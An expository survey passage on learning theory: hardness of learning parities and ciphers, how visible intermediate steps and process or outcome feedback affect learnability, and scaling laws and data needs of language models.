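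These results are impressive for networks that had no built-in preference for parities with few positions, but they don't beat exhaustive search. A simple program can test all 27,405 choices of four positions out of 30 in well under a second.

In most runs the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell abruptly. Barak and colleagues found evidence that training was not searching at random before the drop. A random search would be most likely to find the answer on its first try, with each later try less likely to be the one that succeeds, yet in a million runs none finished much earlier than usual. Training time also depended mainly on a network's random starting weights and much less on which examples it received.

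One explanation is that a hidden unit in an untrained network isn't itself a parity, so it can be very weakly correlated with the target. The gradient is then slightly different for weights on relevant positions, and training gradually amplifies this difference long before it affects the error. The difference shrinks quickly as the number of relevant positions k grows. In one theorem, a network with one hidden layer needs a number of steps that doesn't depend on n, but each step uses a batch of n^(O(k)) examples, so the total work still grows with n.

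Larger problems were also harder in the experiments. For a fixed k, the number of steps at first grew roughly as a power of n, but the exponent increased for longer strings. Label noise matters less here than for elimination, and Barak and colleagues report that their training method tolerates it. Flipping 10% of the labels reduces every correlation with the target to 80% of its original value, so the learner can compensate with about 1.6 times as many examples.

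The search for the relevant positions remains the obstacle. With 10 relevant positions out of 100, a program that tests a billion sets per second needs about five hours. With 20 out of 200, it needs about 50 billion years, although a few hundred examples are still enough to determine the right set. The language model that proposed parity programs in the experiment by Singhal and colleagues had a much easier task, because it only had to propose a familiar function, the parity of all the bits, rather than find an arbitrary set of 20 positions.

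### Ciphers as learning problems

Gaussian elimination learns noise-free parities easily, so they don't show that a class can be hard for every fast learner. Cryptography supplies better candidates, because people design ciphers to be easy to compute with the key and unpredictable without it.

Suppose the target function is the first output bit of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared secret key. With a 128-bit key there are at most 2^128 such functions, and a small circuit computes each one. By the finite-class bound, 9,172 examples are enough to learn the target with 99% accuracy. But no publicly known method finds the key, or an equally good substitute, much faster than trying the keys one by one.

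The general argument uses *pseudorandom functions*, which are families of functions with a secret key that no efficient test can tell apart from random functions. Suppose there were a fast learner for all small circuits. It could be trained on an unknown function's answers for some inputs and tested on others. If the function is random, the learner is right about half the time, because the training answers carry no information about the others. If the function comes from the family, a small circuit computes it, so the learner is right far more often, though even 51% accuracy would be enough to tell the two cases apart. The learner would therefore provide an efficient test, which by definition can't exist.

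In 1989, Kearns and Valiant gave a version based on public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a private key can decrypt it. An attacker can generate unlimited training data for the decryption function by encrypting random messages, then using each encrypted message as an input and one bit of the original as its label. A small circuit that contains the private key computes that function, so a fast learner for small circuits would break the encryption. Kearns and Valiant added precomputed numbers to the input, which made the rest of the decryption simple enough to extend the result to classes such as short logical formulas.

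Secure encryption rules out a universal fast learner, and there are also results in the other direction. Checking whether a small circuit fits a set of examples is easy. Blanc, Koch and colleagues, in *Samplability Makes Learning Easier*, recall Valiant's observation that if every problem with easily checked solutions had a fast randomised algorithm, every class of small circuits would be learnable in polynomial time. They also cite a 1993 theorem about *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. If none exist, learning succeeds for typical targets drawn from any given distribution, as long as an efficient program can generate the inputs.

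### The hardness assumptions in December 2026

All these cryptographic results rest on unproven assumptions, such as that factoring large numbers is hard. Theorists rely on such assumptions because an unconditional proof that some class of small circuits has no fast learner would also settle a version of the P versus NP problem. Several of these assumptions were challenged in 2026.

Breaking a single key doesn't refute such an assumption, because the assumption in the learning results is about how the difficulty grows with key length. In 2020, for instance, researchers factored an 829-bit challenge number for RSA, a common public-key system, without any fundamentally faster algorithm. Records of this kind show that keys of a given length are becoming easier to break, but not that the difficulty grows more slowly with length than assumed.

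Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two AI-assisted attacks. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other worked on versions of AES with fewer rounds of scrambling than the real cipher. Neither affected a system in use. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced jointly that each had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies haven't named the algorithms, so outsiders can't yet tell which hardness results for learning rest on assumptions that no longer hold. They ruled out any effect on the newer US standards for encryption that should withstand quantum computers.

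One of those newer standards relies on a close relative of noisy parity called *learning with errors*. The task is again to solve linear equations with noisy answers, but in arithmetic modulo a number larger than 2. The standard uses a version whose equations have extra algebraic structure. Cryptographers reviewed a new attack on some structured versions in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). As the problem grows in a certain way, the number of quantum operations the attack needs rises much more slowly than experts had expected, but at the sizes in use it would still take far more than 2^1000. Anthropic found no better attack on the unstructured version, with or without a quantum computer, and some of its results strengthen the case for that version's security.

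The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption, held that deciding whether a logical formula of a certain simple form can be true takes time exponential in the number of variables. OpenAI refuted it in October with an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly. Every lower bound proved by assuming the hypothesis has lost that proof but may still be true. The algorithm makes no practical difference for formulas that anyone could write down. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that it is just an exhaustive search on any formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses.

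Another assumption, the Unique Games Conjecture, has become a theorem. It concerns systems of constraints on pairs of variables, where each value of one variable allows exactly one value of the other. It states that telling systems where almost all constraints can be satisfied at once from systems where very few can is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes the proof, which OpenAI released in October 2026 with a certificate from the proof checker Lean.

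At least one result on agnostic learning depended on this conjecture. *Hardness Results for Agnostically Learning Low-Degree Polynomial Threshold Functions* (Diakonikolas, O'Donnell, Servedio and Wu, 2011) considered rules that answer "yes" when a polynomial of some fixed degree in the inputs is positive. It showed that no polynomial-time algorithm can always find such a rule that fits 51% of the examples, even when one exists that fits 99%. Now that the conjecture has been proved, the result depends only on P ≠ NP.

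Other hardness results for agnostic learning do not depend on the conjecture. Some concern half-spaces, which are rules that compare a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold. Researchers had already proved directly that finding a half-space with much better than chance agreement can be NP-hard, but these proofs cover only learners that must return a half-space. Barak and colleagues cite a 2014 result on half-spaces that also covers learners that may return any function, which Klivans and Kothari derived from the presumed hardness of noisy parity.

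If someone found a fast factoring algorithm, the Kearns–Valiant argument from factoring would no longer show that anything is hard to learn. The algorithm would provide a way to learn only those targets that encode factoring problems. Small circuits as a class would remain hard to learn as long as some other one-way function existed. The statistical query bound for parities would also still hold, because it needs no cryptographic assumption.

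### Examples from an efficient source

PAC learning requires success on every target in the class and every input distribution, so one contrived combination of the two is enough to make a class hard. The hard target may be one that a practical learner would never need to learn, such as AES encryption for a spam filter. A hardness result for a class therefore doesn't by itself show that a particular real task is hard. This limit also applies to the argument that learning human-level ability from data is intractable.

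In a paper for the 2026 ITCS conference on theoretical computer science, Blanc and colleagues examined the requirement about sources. Standard PAC learning requires a fast learner but allows inputs from a source that no fast program could imitate. In *samplable* PAC learning, the source must be an efficient program that turns random bits into inputs, though the learner still isn't told which program. This seems a mild restriction, since a source that takes longer than the age of the universe to produce one input has little practical relevance.

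Requiring the examples to come from an efficient source can make a class much easier to learn. Let H be a patternless set containing a millionth of all 100-bit strings, and take the class of all functions that answer "no" outside H and anything at all inside it. This class shatters H, so its VC dimension is about 10^24, and standard PAC learning would need an impossible number of examples. But an efficient source must either spread its inputs widely and almost never hit H, or return members of H that it has stored, and a program of limited size can store only a limited number. The learner can therefore memorise the examples it has seen and answer "no" to everything else. Blanc and colleagues prove that suitable sets H exist and that this method learns the class in polynomial time.

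In another version of the result, each target function can be computed by a small circuit. The construction combines pseudorandom functions with a set H whose members are easy to recognise but hard to generate. This version depends on two unproved assumptions, that one-way functions exist and that sets like H exist. The second assumption is new and would itself imply P ≠ NP.

Some hardness results therefore depend on inputs that would never occur, but the results on parity and ciphers use uniformly random strings, which anyone can produce by tossing coins. Anyone objecting to these results has to argue that real tasks rarely contain such functions, or that real inputs are rarely so uniform. Blanc and colleagues regard efficient sampling as a minimum requirement for a realistic source of data, and real data have much more structure than that.

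Even a small amount of structure can make a parity easy to learn. Suppose again that 10 of 100 positions are relevant, but each bit is now a 1 only 10% of the time instead of half the time. If 1 stands for "yes" and 0 for "no", a relevant bit matches the answer on 56.7% of strings and an irrelevant bit on 54.3%. With 30,000 examples, a learner can check the positions one at a time and almost certainly identify exactly which are relevant, without searching through sets of positions. Barak and colleagues cite several proofs that neural networks can learn parities efficiently when the inputs are suitably non-uniform. Training data can also help by including the intermediate steps of the calculation. Joshi and colleagues show that this can make learning tractable in cases where final answers alone may not.

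## Does seeing the intermediate steps make a hard function learnable?

In all the hard cases above, the training data include the input and the answer but not the calculation between them. Adding the calculation can remove the need for the search.

Joshi and colleagues study this with a mathematical model based on how language models produce text. A language model reads a string of *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, adds one token to the end, and repeats this on the longer string. In the mathematical model, a fixed rule f adds T tokens this way, and the last one is the answer. The added tokens before it are the intermediate steps, often called a *chain of thought*. With *end-to-end supervision*, the learner sees only inputs and final answers, while with *step supervision* it also sees the intermediate steps. In both cases, the learner is tested only on its final answer.

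### How many examples the steps save

Suppose f comes from a class of rules with VC dimension d, and every token is 0 or 1. Joshi and colleagues prove that, ignoring ε, δ and constant factors, T·d examples are enough with end-to-end supervision and d·log T are enough with step supervision. For d = 10 and T = 1,000, these bounds are 10,000 and roughly 100 examples.

The difference comes from the number of strings on which f's output matters. With visible steps, each example splits into T smaller ones, each a string so far and the token that follows it. So m examples give mT strings, on which a class of VC dimension d can produce at most (emT/d)^d different patterns of outputs. The number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of that count, which gives the d·log T term. When the steps are hidden, the strings f is applied to after its first token depend on f itself, and each input could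 lead to about 2^T of them. Replacing mT with m·2^T in the count changes the d·log T term to T·d.

Some classes do require the larger number of examples. Joshi and colleagues construct classes for which any learner with fewer than T·d/2 end-to-end examples has at least an 80% chance of ending with an error of 25% or more. But if the class of rules is finite, the bound based on ln|F| applies with or without steps and doesn't depend on T. Seeing the steps also saves computing time, which is more important than the savings in examples.

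### Linear thresholds

A linear threshold rule gives each of the last d bits a weight, adds up the weights of the bits that are 1, adds a constant b, and outputs 1 if the total is at least 0. Take d = 2 and a rule that outputs 0 only after two 1s. Starting from 11, it produces 0, then 1, then 1. If w₁ is the weight of the earlier bit and w₂ that of the later one, the three visible steps give the learner three conditions:

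- w₁ + w₂ + b < 0, because 0 follows 11
- w₁ + b ≥ 0, because 1 follows 10
- w₂ + b ≥ 0, because 1 follows 01

Any numbers that meet these conditions, such as −1, −1 and 1.5, reproduce the rule on every input, even 00, which never appeared. *Linear programming* is a standard method for finding numbers that satisfy many such inequalities at once, and it runs in polynomial time.

Now suppose the learner sees only that the third token is 1. The first two tokens could have been 00, 01, 10 or 11, and each possibility gives a different set of inequalities. With T steps, each example has 2^(T−1) possibilities, and the learner must find a single set of weights that fits at least one possibility for every example.

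Joshi and colleagues prove that no method avoids this difficulty in general, assuming that no fast algorithm learns threshold circuits of some fixed depth. A threshold circuit is a network in which each unit applies its own threshold rule. They encode any such circuit as one threshold rule applied many times, so a fast end-to-end learner for repeated thresholds would also learn the circuits. The assumption follows from any one of several others, including that it is hard to factor certain large numbers and that it is hard to find short vectors in lattices.

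On the order of d² examples with only final answers are enough to learn this class, however large T is, because there are at most 2^(O(d²)) different threshold rules on d bits. The obstacle is therefore not a shortage of examples. Joshi and colleagues leave open whether seeing the intermediate steps reduces the number of examples this class needs.

### Filling in a Turing machine's table

A learner that sees only final answers has to search through far too many possible transition tables to learn a 100-state Turing machine. Seeing the intermediate steps makes that search unnecessary. In the construction by Joshi and colleagues, each token records the state the machine enters, the symbol it writes and the direction it moves in one step.

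f predicts the next token from the machine's current state and the symbol at its current position on the tape. The last token contains the state. Adding up all the moves gives the position, and the symbol there is the last one placed by the machine or the input, or a blank if there is none. These calculations are the same for every machine, so the learner doesn't have to learn them. Machines differ only in their tables, and every visible step reveals one entry. The learner copies each entry into an empty table and arbitrarily fills in any it never sees.

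A two-state machine can compute the parity of all the bits in a string by moving left through them, starting from the blank to their right. Its state records whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd, and whenever it reads a blank it writes 0 for even or 1 for odd. Its table has six entries, one for each combination of a state with 0, 1 or a blank. A run on the string 101 uses four of them, and a run on 10 includes the remaining two. These two worked examples therefore give the learner the complete table, which computes parity for strings of any length.

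A 100-state machine has a table of 300 entries. The learned table can fail on a new input only if the run uses an entry that no training run used. Entries that runs use often almost certainly appear in training, and new runs rarely use the others. With m training examples, each entry adds at most 1/(em) to the average error, where e is about 2.718. About 11,000 examples are therefore enough to keep the average error at or below 1%, and the learner needs to read through the runs only once.

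*Attention*, the operation that transformers use to retrieve information from earlier tokens, is well suited to looking up the symbol on the tape. It compares a "query" from the current token with a "key" from each earlier one and returns the "values" of the best matches. Here the query is the machine's current position, the keys are the positions where earlier steps wrote, and the values are the symbols they wrote. If several steps wrote at the same position, the most recent symbol is used. To find the current position, the transformer uses attention again to average all the moves so far, then multiplies the average by the number of tokens.

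A threshold rule that uses only the last d bits can't do this because it ignores older bits, and a larger d requires more examples. Attention can use bits from any distance back without extra parameters. This explains why an architecture with attention suits the task, but it isn't evidence that transformers trained on ordinary text carry out such a procedure.

### One rule or a new rule for every step

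Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, had already proved that even linear predictors can approximate any function that a Turing machine computes efficiently, provided the training data contain suitable steps. Malach's version uses a separate predictor for each step, so what the learner finds out about one step doesn't help with the next, and the number of examples grows in proportion to T. Comparing the two theories shows that visible steps reduce computing time, while using the same rule at every step reduces the number of examples needed.

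Malach also counted the intermediate tokens a learner needs and called this number the *length complexity*. A richer class of predictors can use fewer tokens but needs more examples or more computing time. For parities of n bits, Malach reduced the number of tokens from about n in earlier work to about log n. Intermediate steps can help a good deal even without attention. In an experiment, a network with 775 million parameters and no attention learned to multiply four-digit numbers from worked examples, about as well as a transformer with 7 billion parameters.

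Later work removed the remaining log T from the bound for a single repeated rule, so learning to produce a long chain takes no more examples, up to a constant factor, than learning to produce one token. In *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026) report that Li had already shown this. But Li's method must build an enormous graph for each new input. Altabaa and colleagues get the same result for binary tokens with *bagging*, a technique from the 1990s. The learner draws several random samples from its training data, fits one rule to each, and chooses each token by a vote among the rules.

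A single rule that fits all the data may still make a mistake somewhere along the chain, and this is more likely in a longer chain. Rules fitted to different samples tend to make mistakes at different steps, so most of them are right at any one step. With δ = 0.05, 16 rules are enough for chains of 1,000 steps and 26 for chains of a million.

### Steps from several thinkers

All these theorems assume that a single rule generates the steps in the training data, but real datasets mix textbook solutions, forum posts, programs and the output of other models. In *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers*, Joshi, Magen and colleagues (2026) asked what happens when several sources give the same correct answers but reach them in different ways.

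Two sources can be enough to make learning hard again, even if the learner knows which source wrote each example. Suppose one source checks a list of conditions that must all hold, so when the answer is "yes", every step is also "yes". The other looks for any one of several sufficient conditions, so when the answer is "no", every step is also "no". If the first source supplies all the "yes" examples and the second all the "no" examples, the steps only repeat the answer. The proof builds two such sources for the decryption function of a lattice-based cipher, so a fast learner would break the cipher.

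A related result covers mixtures in which every source provides examples for all kinds of inputs, but the examples aren't labeled by source. A modest number of examples from any one source would make learning easy. But under similar assumptions, no fast algorithm can pick them out of the mixture when the number of sources grows with the size of the problem, even very slowly.

The difficulty goes away if the learner can choose which examples to get steps for. It starts with many inputs and final answers, asks one source to write out the steps for a small batch, and fits a rule to them. It then gives more weight to the examples this rule gets wrong, draws a new batch, and asks for steps again, possibly from a different source. A weighted vote of the resulting rules can reach any desired accuracy. The number of worked examples per batch doesn't depend on that accuracy, and the number of batches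 grows only slowly as the permitted error shrinks. This technique, called *boosting*, works here because each batch comes from a single source.

Intermediate steps can make noisy parity much easier to learn. Suppose 20 of 200 positions are relevant, and each worked example gives the running parity as it adds the relevant bits one at a time. Each step has a 10% chance of an error, which carries over into all later steps. The final answer is then right only 50.6% of the time, so it's almost useless by itself. But the change from one step to the next matches a single relevant bit in 90% of cases. Across 100 examples that add the bits in the same order, the right position matches this change about 90 times and each wrong one about 50 times. The learner can therefore identify all 20 positions with less than a 1% chance of failure, without searching through sets of positions.

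If each example adds the bits in a different order, the learner can't match a given step to a given position. It can still add up the changes in each example and look for positions that are correlated with the total. Joshi, Magen and colleagues prove that this works however the orders are chosen, but the number of examples needed grows with the number of relevant positions. If every example uses the same order, the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the string's length.

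They also trained small transformers on parities with 100 bits, this time without noise. The networks learned parities of 50, 75 and 90 relevant bits perfectly, whether all examples used one order or each used a random one. With one order, the number of examples needed to pass 95% accuracy hardly depended on the number of relevant bits. With random orders, it rose roughly in proportion to the number of relevant bits. In this case mixing sources slowed learning but didn't prevent it, which suggests that the hardness results apply more to unlucky combinations of sources than to typical ones.

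### Learning from the final result by trial and error

*Reinforcement learning* doesn't require anyone to write out the steps. The learner produces its own attempts, receives scores for them, and becomes more likely to repeat choices that led to high scores. The scores can be for the final result only (*outcome feedback*) or for every step (*process feedback*).

A learner that gets each step of a 20-step task right half the time will get all 20 right in one attempt out of 2^20, or 1,048,576, on average. Until the first success, outcome feedback gives it no guidance because every attempt gets the same feedback. With process feedback, the learner can retry each step until it succeeds, which takes an average of two tries per step, or 40 for the whole task.

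The difference depends heavily on how accurate the learner already is. A learner that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds on 12% of its attempts, so its first success takes about eight attempts on average. Outcome feedback is therefore much more useful for a model that has already learned from worked examples than for one that starts from nothing.

This example seems to conflict with a theorem in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) that outcome and process feedback are about equally informative. The theorem concerns learning from previously recorded attempts. Each attempt is a series of H states with one action taken in each, and its final score is the sum of unknown rewards for the individual actions. The guarantee depends on a *coverage coefficient* C. If C is 10, no strategy under consideration takes any action in any state more than ten times as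 often as the recorded attempts do.

With outcome feedback, the number of attempts needed to come within ε of the best strategy grows at most in proportion to C·H³/ε² times the logarithm of the number of candidate reward functions. With process feedback, the number of attempts also grows in proportion to C/ε² in the worst case, so the two numbers differ by at most a polynomial in H. The method is to find step rewards whose sums match the recorded scores and treat them as process feedback.

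This can work even though a reward that is too high at one step and too low at another can still give the right sum. Different attempts pass through the same state and then continue differently. If the errors before that state varied between attempts, later errors couldn't cancel them in every combination of beginning and continuation, so some sums would be wrong. Jia and colleagues use this to prove that wrong sums can stay hidden only in states that the recorded attempts rarely visit.

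The 20-step task fits the theorem once we calculate C. Suppose first that each step always offers the same two options and that the score is the number of right choices. Random guessing picks each option half the time, so C is 2. Each attempt gives one linear equation for the 20 unknown right choices, and 20 random attempts almost always determine them, so outcome feedback works very well in this case.

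Now let the score be 1 if all 20 choices are right and 0 otherwise. The value of the last choice then depends on all the earlier ones, so the state has to include the whole sequence so far. A perfect strategy always completes the right sequence, and random guessing does so once in 1,048,576 attempts, so C is at least 1,048,576. The theorem still holds, but it no longer implies that a small number of attempts is enough.

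Process feedback on recorded attempts would have the same problem if the right choice at each step could depend on all the earlier ones, because hardly any of the attempts would contain the later situations that matter. Jia and colleagues point out that language models are usually in this less favourable situation, since their state is the entire text so far. The learner that needed only 40 tries instead used the feedback to decide what to try next, and so reached sequences that random guessing almost never produces.

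### The cost of exploration

When the learner chooses its own attempts, it can need exponentially fewer of them with process feedback than with outcome feedback. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) constructs a task with only two steps whose reward depends on d unknown numbers. The number of attempts needed grows roughly as d² with process feedback but exponentially in d with outcome feedback, even though the learner knows exactly how its actions change the state.

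Chen and colleagues also show that exploration from outcomes alone is feasible if some single source of data would cover every strategy under consideration reasonably well, even if the learner doesn't know that source. The method for recorded attempts has to change, though, because a learner that first settles on step rewards and then explores using them can get stuck where new attempts no longer correct its mistakes. Their algorithm instead revises rewards and strategy together, and favours explanations of the data that allow a high score.

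Another problem with long tasks is that an early step may have little visible effect on the result. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) models this as a signal that each later step multiplies by a factor below 1. In one example the factor is 0.85, and 10,000 final results are enough to judge steps up to about 47 places from the end. Because the signal shrinks exponentially, doubling the number of results extends this range by only about four steps. An intermediate check helps because the steps before it can be judged from the check instead of the final result. If the signal fades at the same rate everywhere, spacing the checks evenly makes the weakest signal as strong as possible. Emadi notes that this setting is outside the coverage condition of Jia and colleagues.

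The signal fades faster in some tasks than in others. An early mistake is easy to detect from outcomes if a single mistake ruins the result and the learner almost always gets later steps right.

Process feedback can also reward invalid reasoning. If each of 100 steps is independently right 99% of the time, an attempt contains 99 right steps on average, but only 37% of attempts get every step right. Emadi argues that training on the sum of the step scores therefore favours reasoning that is mostly right but invalid.

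### Where the steps come from

Language models already train on many worked solutions written by people, and collections for further training add more. Joshi, Magen and colleagues describe one such collection, with solutions taken from school exercises, mathematical olympiads and online forums and rewritten in a uniform format. In their theory, this rewriting helps even when every solution is already correct, because it makes the data more like data from a single source.

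When nobody has written the steps down, a model can generate them and a person can mark each one as right or wrong. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) compared ways of training a model to pick the best of 500 solutions to a mathematics problem. Training on marks for each step gave better results than training on marks for the whole solution, at every amount of data tested. Because human marks are expensive, a larger marking model supplied the step marks for this comparison. Checking only the final answer also accepts solutions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning.

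A cheaper method estimates the value of a step from final answers. The model continues many times from the same point, and the share of continuations that reach the right answer estimates the chance of success. Jia and colleagues show that the correct reward for a step is how much it changes this chance. These changes add up to the overall improvement, but adding up the chances themselves can favour a worse strategy.

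This method doesn't work if the model starts out very weak. In the 20-step task, only one continuation in 524,288 succeeds even after a correct first step, so a few hundred continuations would almost certainly show no difference between a correct first step and a wrong one. The method can also give a wrong step a high score, because the model may correct its mistake later.

Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, trained a step checker without any step marks. Their model reads a solution, reasons about it, marks each step, and then judges whether the whole solution is correct. Training rewards only the final judgement, but the step marks also improve, because finding the faulty step is often the easiest way to judge a solution correctly.

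Training on 3,200 solutions marked only as right or wrong raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on ProcessBench from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100. ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the first mistake in a mathematical solution. The much larger Claude 4.7 Opus scored 79.3 without special training. The method relies on a close link between the steps and the result, and this link is weaker when a model uses tools or talks to a customer over many turns. On a benchmark of such tasks, the model found 49.1% of first mistakes after the same training, up from 43.7%.

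## How much data do real systems need, and what reduces the need?

Fan and colleagues trained their step checker on 3,200 marked solutions, but it began as a language model that had already learned from a huge amount of text. Theory can't predict how much text such a model needs, because nobody knows the length of the shortest program that predicts English. Developers measure the requirement by training models on different amounts of data and fitting a curve to the results.

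### Scaling laws as measured sample complexity

The usual measure is how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the scoring with the sentence "I really like chocolate". We take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to "chocolate" after "I really like". The average of this value over every token in a text is the *loss*, or log-perplexity. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69.

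For a model large enough that its size isn't the limit, the loss after training on D tokens roughly follows a *scaling law*:

L = E + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited data, since even a perfect predictor can't determine which of several sensible words a writer will choose. B/D^β is the loss that more data can reduce. To halve it, a developer has to multiply D by 2^(1/β).

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) estimated β at about 0.28, so halving the reducible loss took about 12 times the data. The paper's model, Chinchilla, was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which left a reducible loss of about 0.16 by its formula. Reaching 0.08 would have taken about 17 trillion tokens. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed the data from a chart in the first paper and estimated β at about 0.37,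 which lowers the factor from 12 to 6.5. Both estimates are now out of date because they describe the training methods and web text of 2022.

PAC bounds are more favourable than the scaling law, since halving the permitted error only doubles the number of examples needed, or quadruples it in the agnostic case. The two don't measure quite the same thing, because PAC bounds concern the error rate and a scaling law concerns average loss. A scaling law also isn't guaranteed to hold for other sources of text or other kinds of network. But the low exponent suggests that much of what a model has yet to learn comes up rarely.

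### Training sets, childhood and the supply of text

Meta disclosed in April 2025 that its Llama 4 Scout model had trained on about 40 trillion tokens, some of them from images. Alibaba reported 36 trillion for Qwen3 that month. The leading American labs rarely publish such totals. Patel and Han (2026) write loosely of "hundreds of trillions of tokens" for the largest current models in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*.

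Children learn language from far less data. The organisers of BabyLM, a yearly contest in training language models on small amounts of text, estimate that a child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Forty trillion tokens are about 30 trillion words, which is 300,000 times that figure.

BabyLM entrants train on either 10 million or 100 million words. *GPT or BERT: why not both?* (Charpentier and Samuel, 2024) describes a winner of the 2024 round. One test presents two nearly identical sentences, only one of them grammatical. The model preferred the grammatical one about 81% of the time when trained on 10 million words and 86% when trained on 100 million, while individual people manage about 89%. On a test of basic knowledge about the physical and social world, where guessing scores 50%, it reached only about 55% and 58%.

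The number of words a child encounters is therefore nearly enough for learning this kind of grammar, but not for learning about the world, which children also do by looking at things and handling them. The comparison also understates what large models learn, which includes many languages, programming and a good deal of medicine and law. The BabyLM organisers found that entries using more computation generally scored higher, so some of the reduction in data came from using more computation.

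Villalobos, Ho and colleagues forecast in the 2024 version of *Will we run out of data?* that if training sets kept growing as they had, language models would use up the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. They estimated the stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, after adjusting for quality and repeated use.

The first year of that period is nearly over, and pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from general text, has not stalled. OpenAI and Anthropic both report that their losses kept falling through 2026. It is harder to tell whether the labs have used most of the public text. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per token for each parameter in use, and Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations. Within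 that limit, a model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time can process at most 167 trillion tokens, about half the estimated stock. A model that uses 50 billion could process all of it. Anthropic hasn't disclosed how many parameters its models use at a time.

The forecast hasn't failed, but running out of new text matters less than many readers expected because developers have found several ways to need less of it.

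### Prior knowledge as a shorter description

The program-length bound counts the bits needed to describe the target from scratch. A pretrained model can serve as a library that the description refers to. For example, a program written from scratch to sort film reviews into favourable and unfavourable ones would have to encode a fair amount about English, including irony, and might take a million bits. For a model already trained on English, the question "Is this review positive?" is enough, and its 24 characters take 192 bits at 8 bits per character.

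With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, a million-bit description gives a bound of about 69 million examples, and a 200-bit description gives about 14,200. The bound falls almost in proportion to the description's length. A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit, so a learner needs at least 200 labels to identify one of 2^200 equally plausible functions, and at least a million to identify one of 2^1,000,000.

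The saving depends on the short description existing, which it won't if pretraining never covered anything like the task. It also depends on fixing the model before drawing the examples, because a model that has already seen the test answers will appear to have learned from very little data.

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) measured something close to this description length in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. Fine-tuning is further training on a particular task, and it normally adjusts all of a model's weights, often hundreds of millions of them. In their experiment, fine-tuning adjusted only 200 numbers, which a fixed random rule spread over all the weights. This achieved 90% of the performance of ordinary fine-tuning at deciding whether two sentences are paraphrases. Models that had pretrained for longer needed fewer numbers.

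Even so, the bound is very conservative. At 32 bits each, 200 numbers take 6,400 bits, for which the bound gives about 444,000 examples, while the paraphrase dataset has fewer than 4,000 for training. The bound explains why prior knowledge helps, but it's no use for estimating how much data to collect.

### Training on a thousand examples, or on one

Fine-tuning a pretrained model can take very few examples. For *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 carefully chosen requests and answers. Judges found its answers as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases. The examples mostly taught the model the form of a helpful answer. The facts it used on other topics came from pretraining, since a thousand answers can't contain them.

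Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) did the same for mathematical reasoning in *s1*. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 questions with worked solutions, which raised its score on the 30 questions of a 2024 competition from 27% to 50%. Training on all 59,000 solutions collected gave 53%, or one more correct answer. Training on 1,000 chosen at random gave only 37%, so the selection mattered. The examples did supply some new information, because another company's stronger model had written the solutions, and each was thousands of tokens long and could carry far more information than a single label.

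The most extreme result comes from *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which trained a small language model for mathematics repeatedly on a single problem. The model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on a set of about 1,200 problems gave the same score.

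A model can't learn to solve hundreds of problems from the answer to one, so it must already have had nearly all of this ability. Much of the gain came from learning to present answers in the format the grading program expected. Wang and colleagues found that only 8.6 percentage points of the gain went beyond this.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) removed even the one correct answer and trained a larger model from the same family with random scores. It still gained 21 points on MATH-500, compared with 29 points with correct scores. Models from other families gained little or nothing from random scores. The benchmark is also in doubt, because a model from this family had probably seen many of its problems in pretraining. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reported in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that the model, shown the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, could often complete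 the rest word for word.

Despite these results, reinforcement learning can teach a model something new if a reliable checker scores enough attempts and enough of them succeed. Each scored attempt can supply up to one bit about what works, and a long run makes millions of attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after such training in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* When both could make hundreds of attempts at each problem, the original models solved more problems, which suggests that training had only made existing solutions more likely. But in *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a model for much longer on more varied tasks, and it solved some problems that the original never solved in any number of attempts.

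### Better, repeated and synthetic data

Better text can also reduce the computing needed for pretraining itself. Patel and Han trained small models using combinations of the training methods and text collections that researchers had published in each year from 2019 to 2025. They tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice. By 2025, better data had cut the computing needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better models had cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were largely independent.

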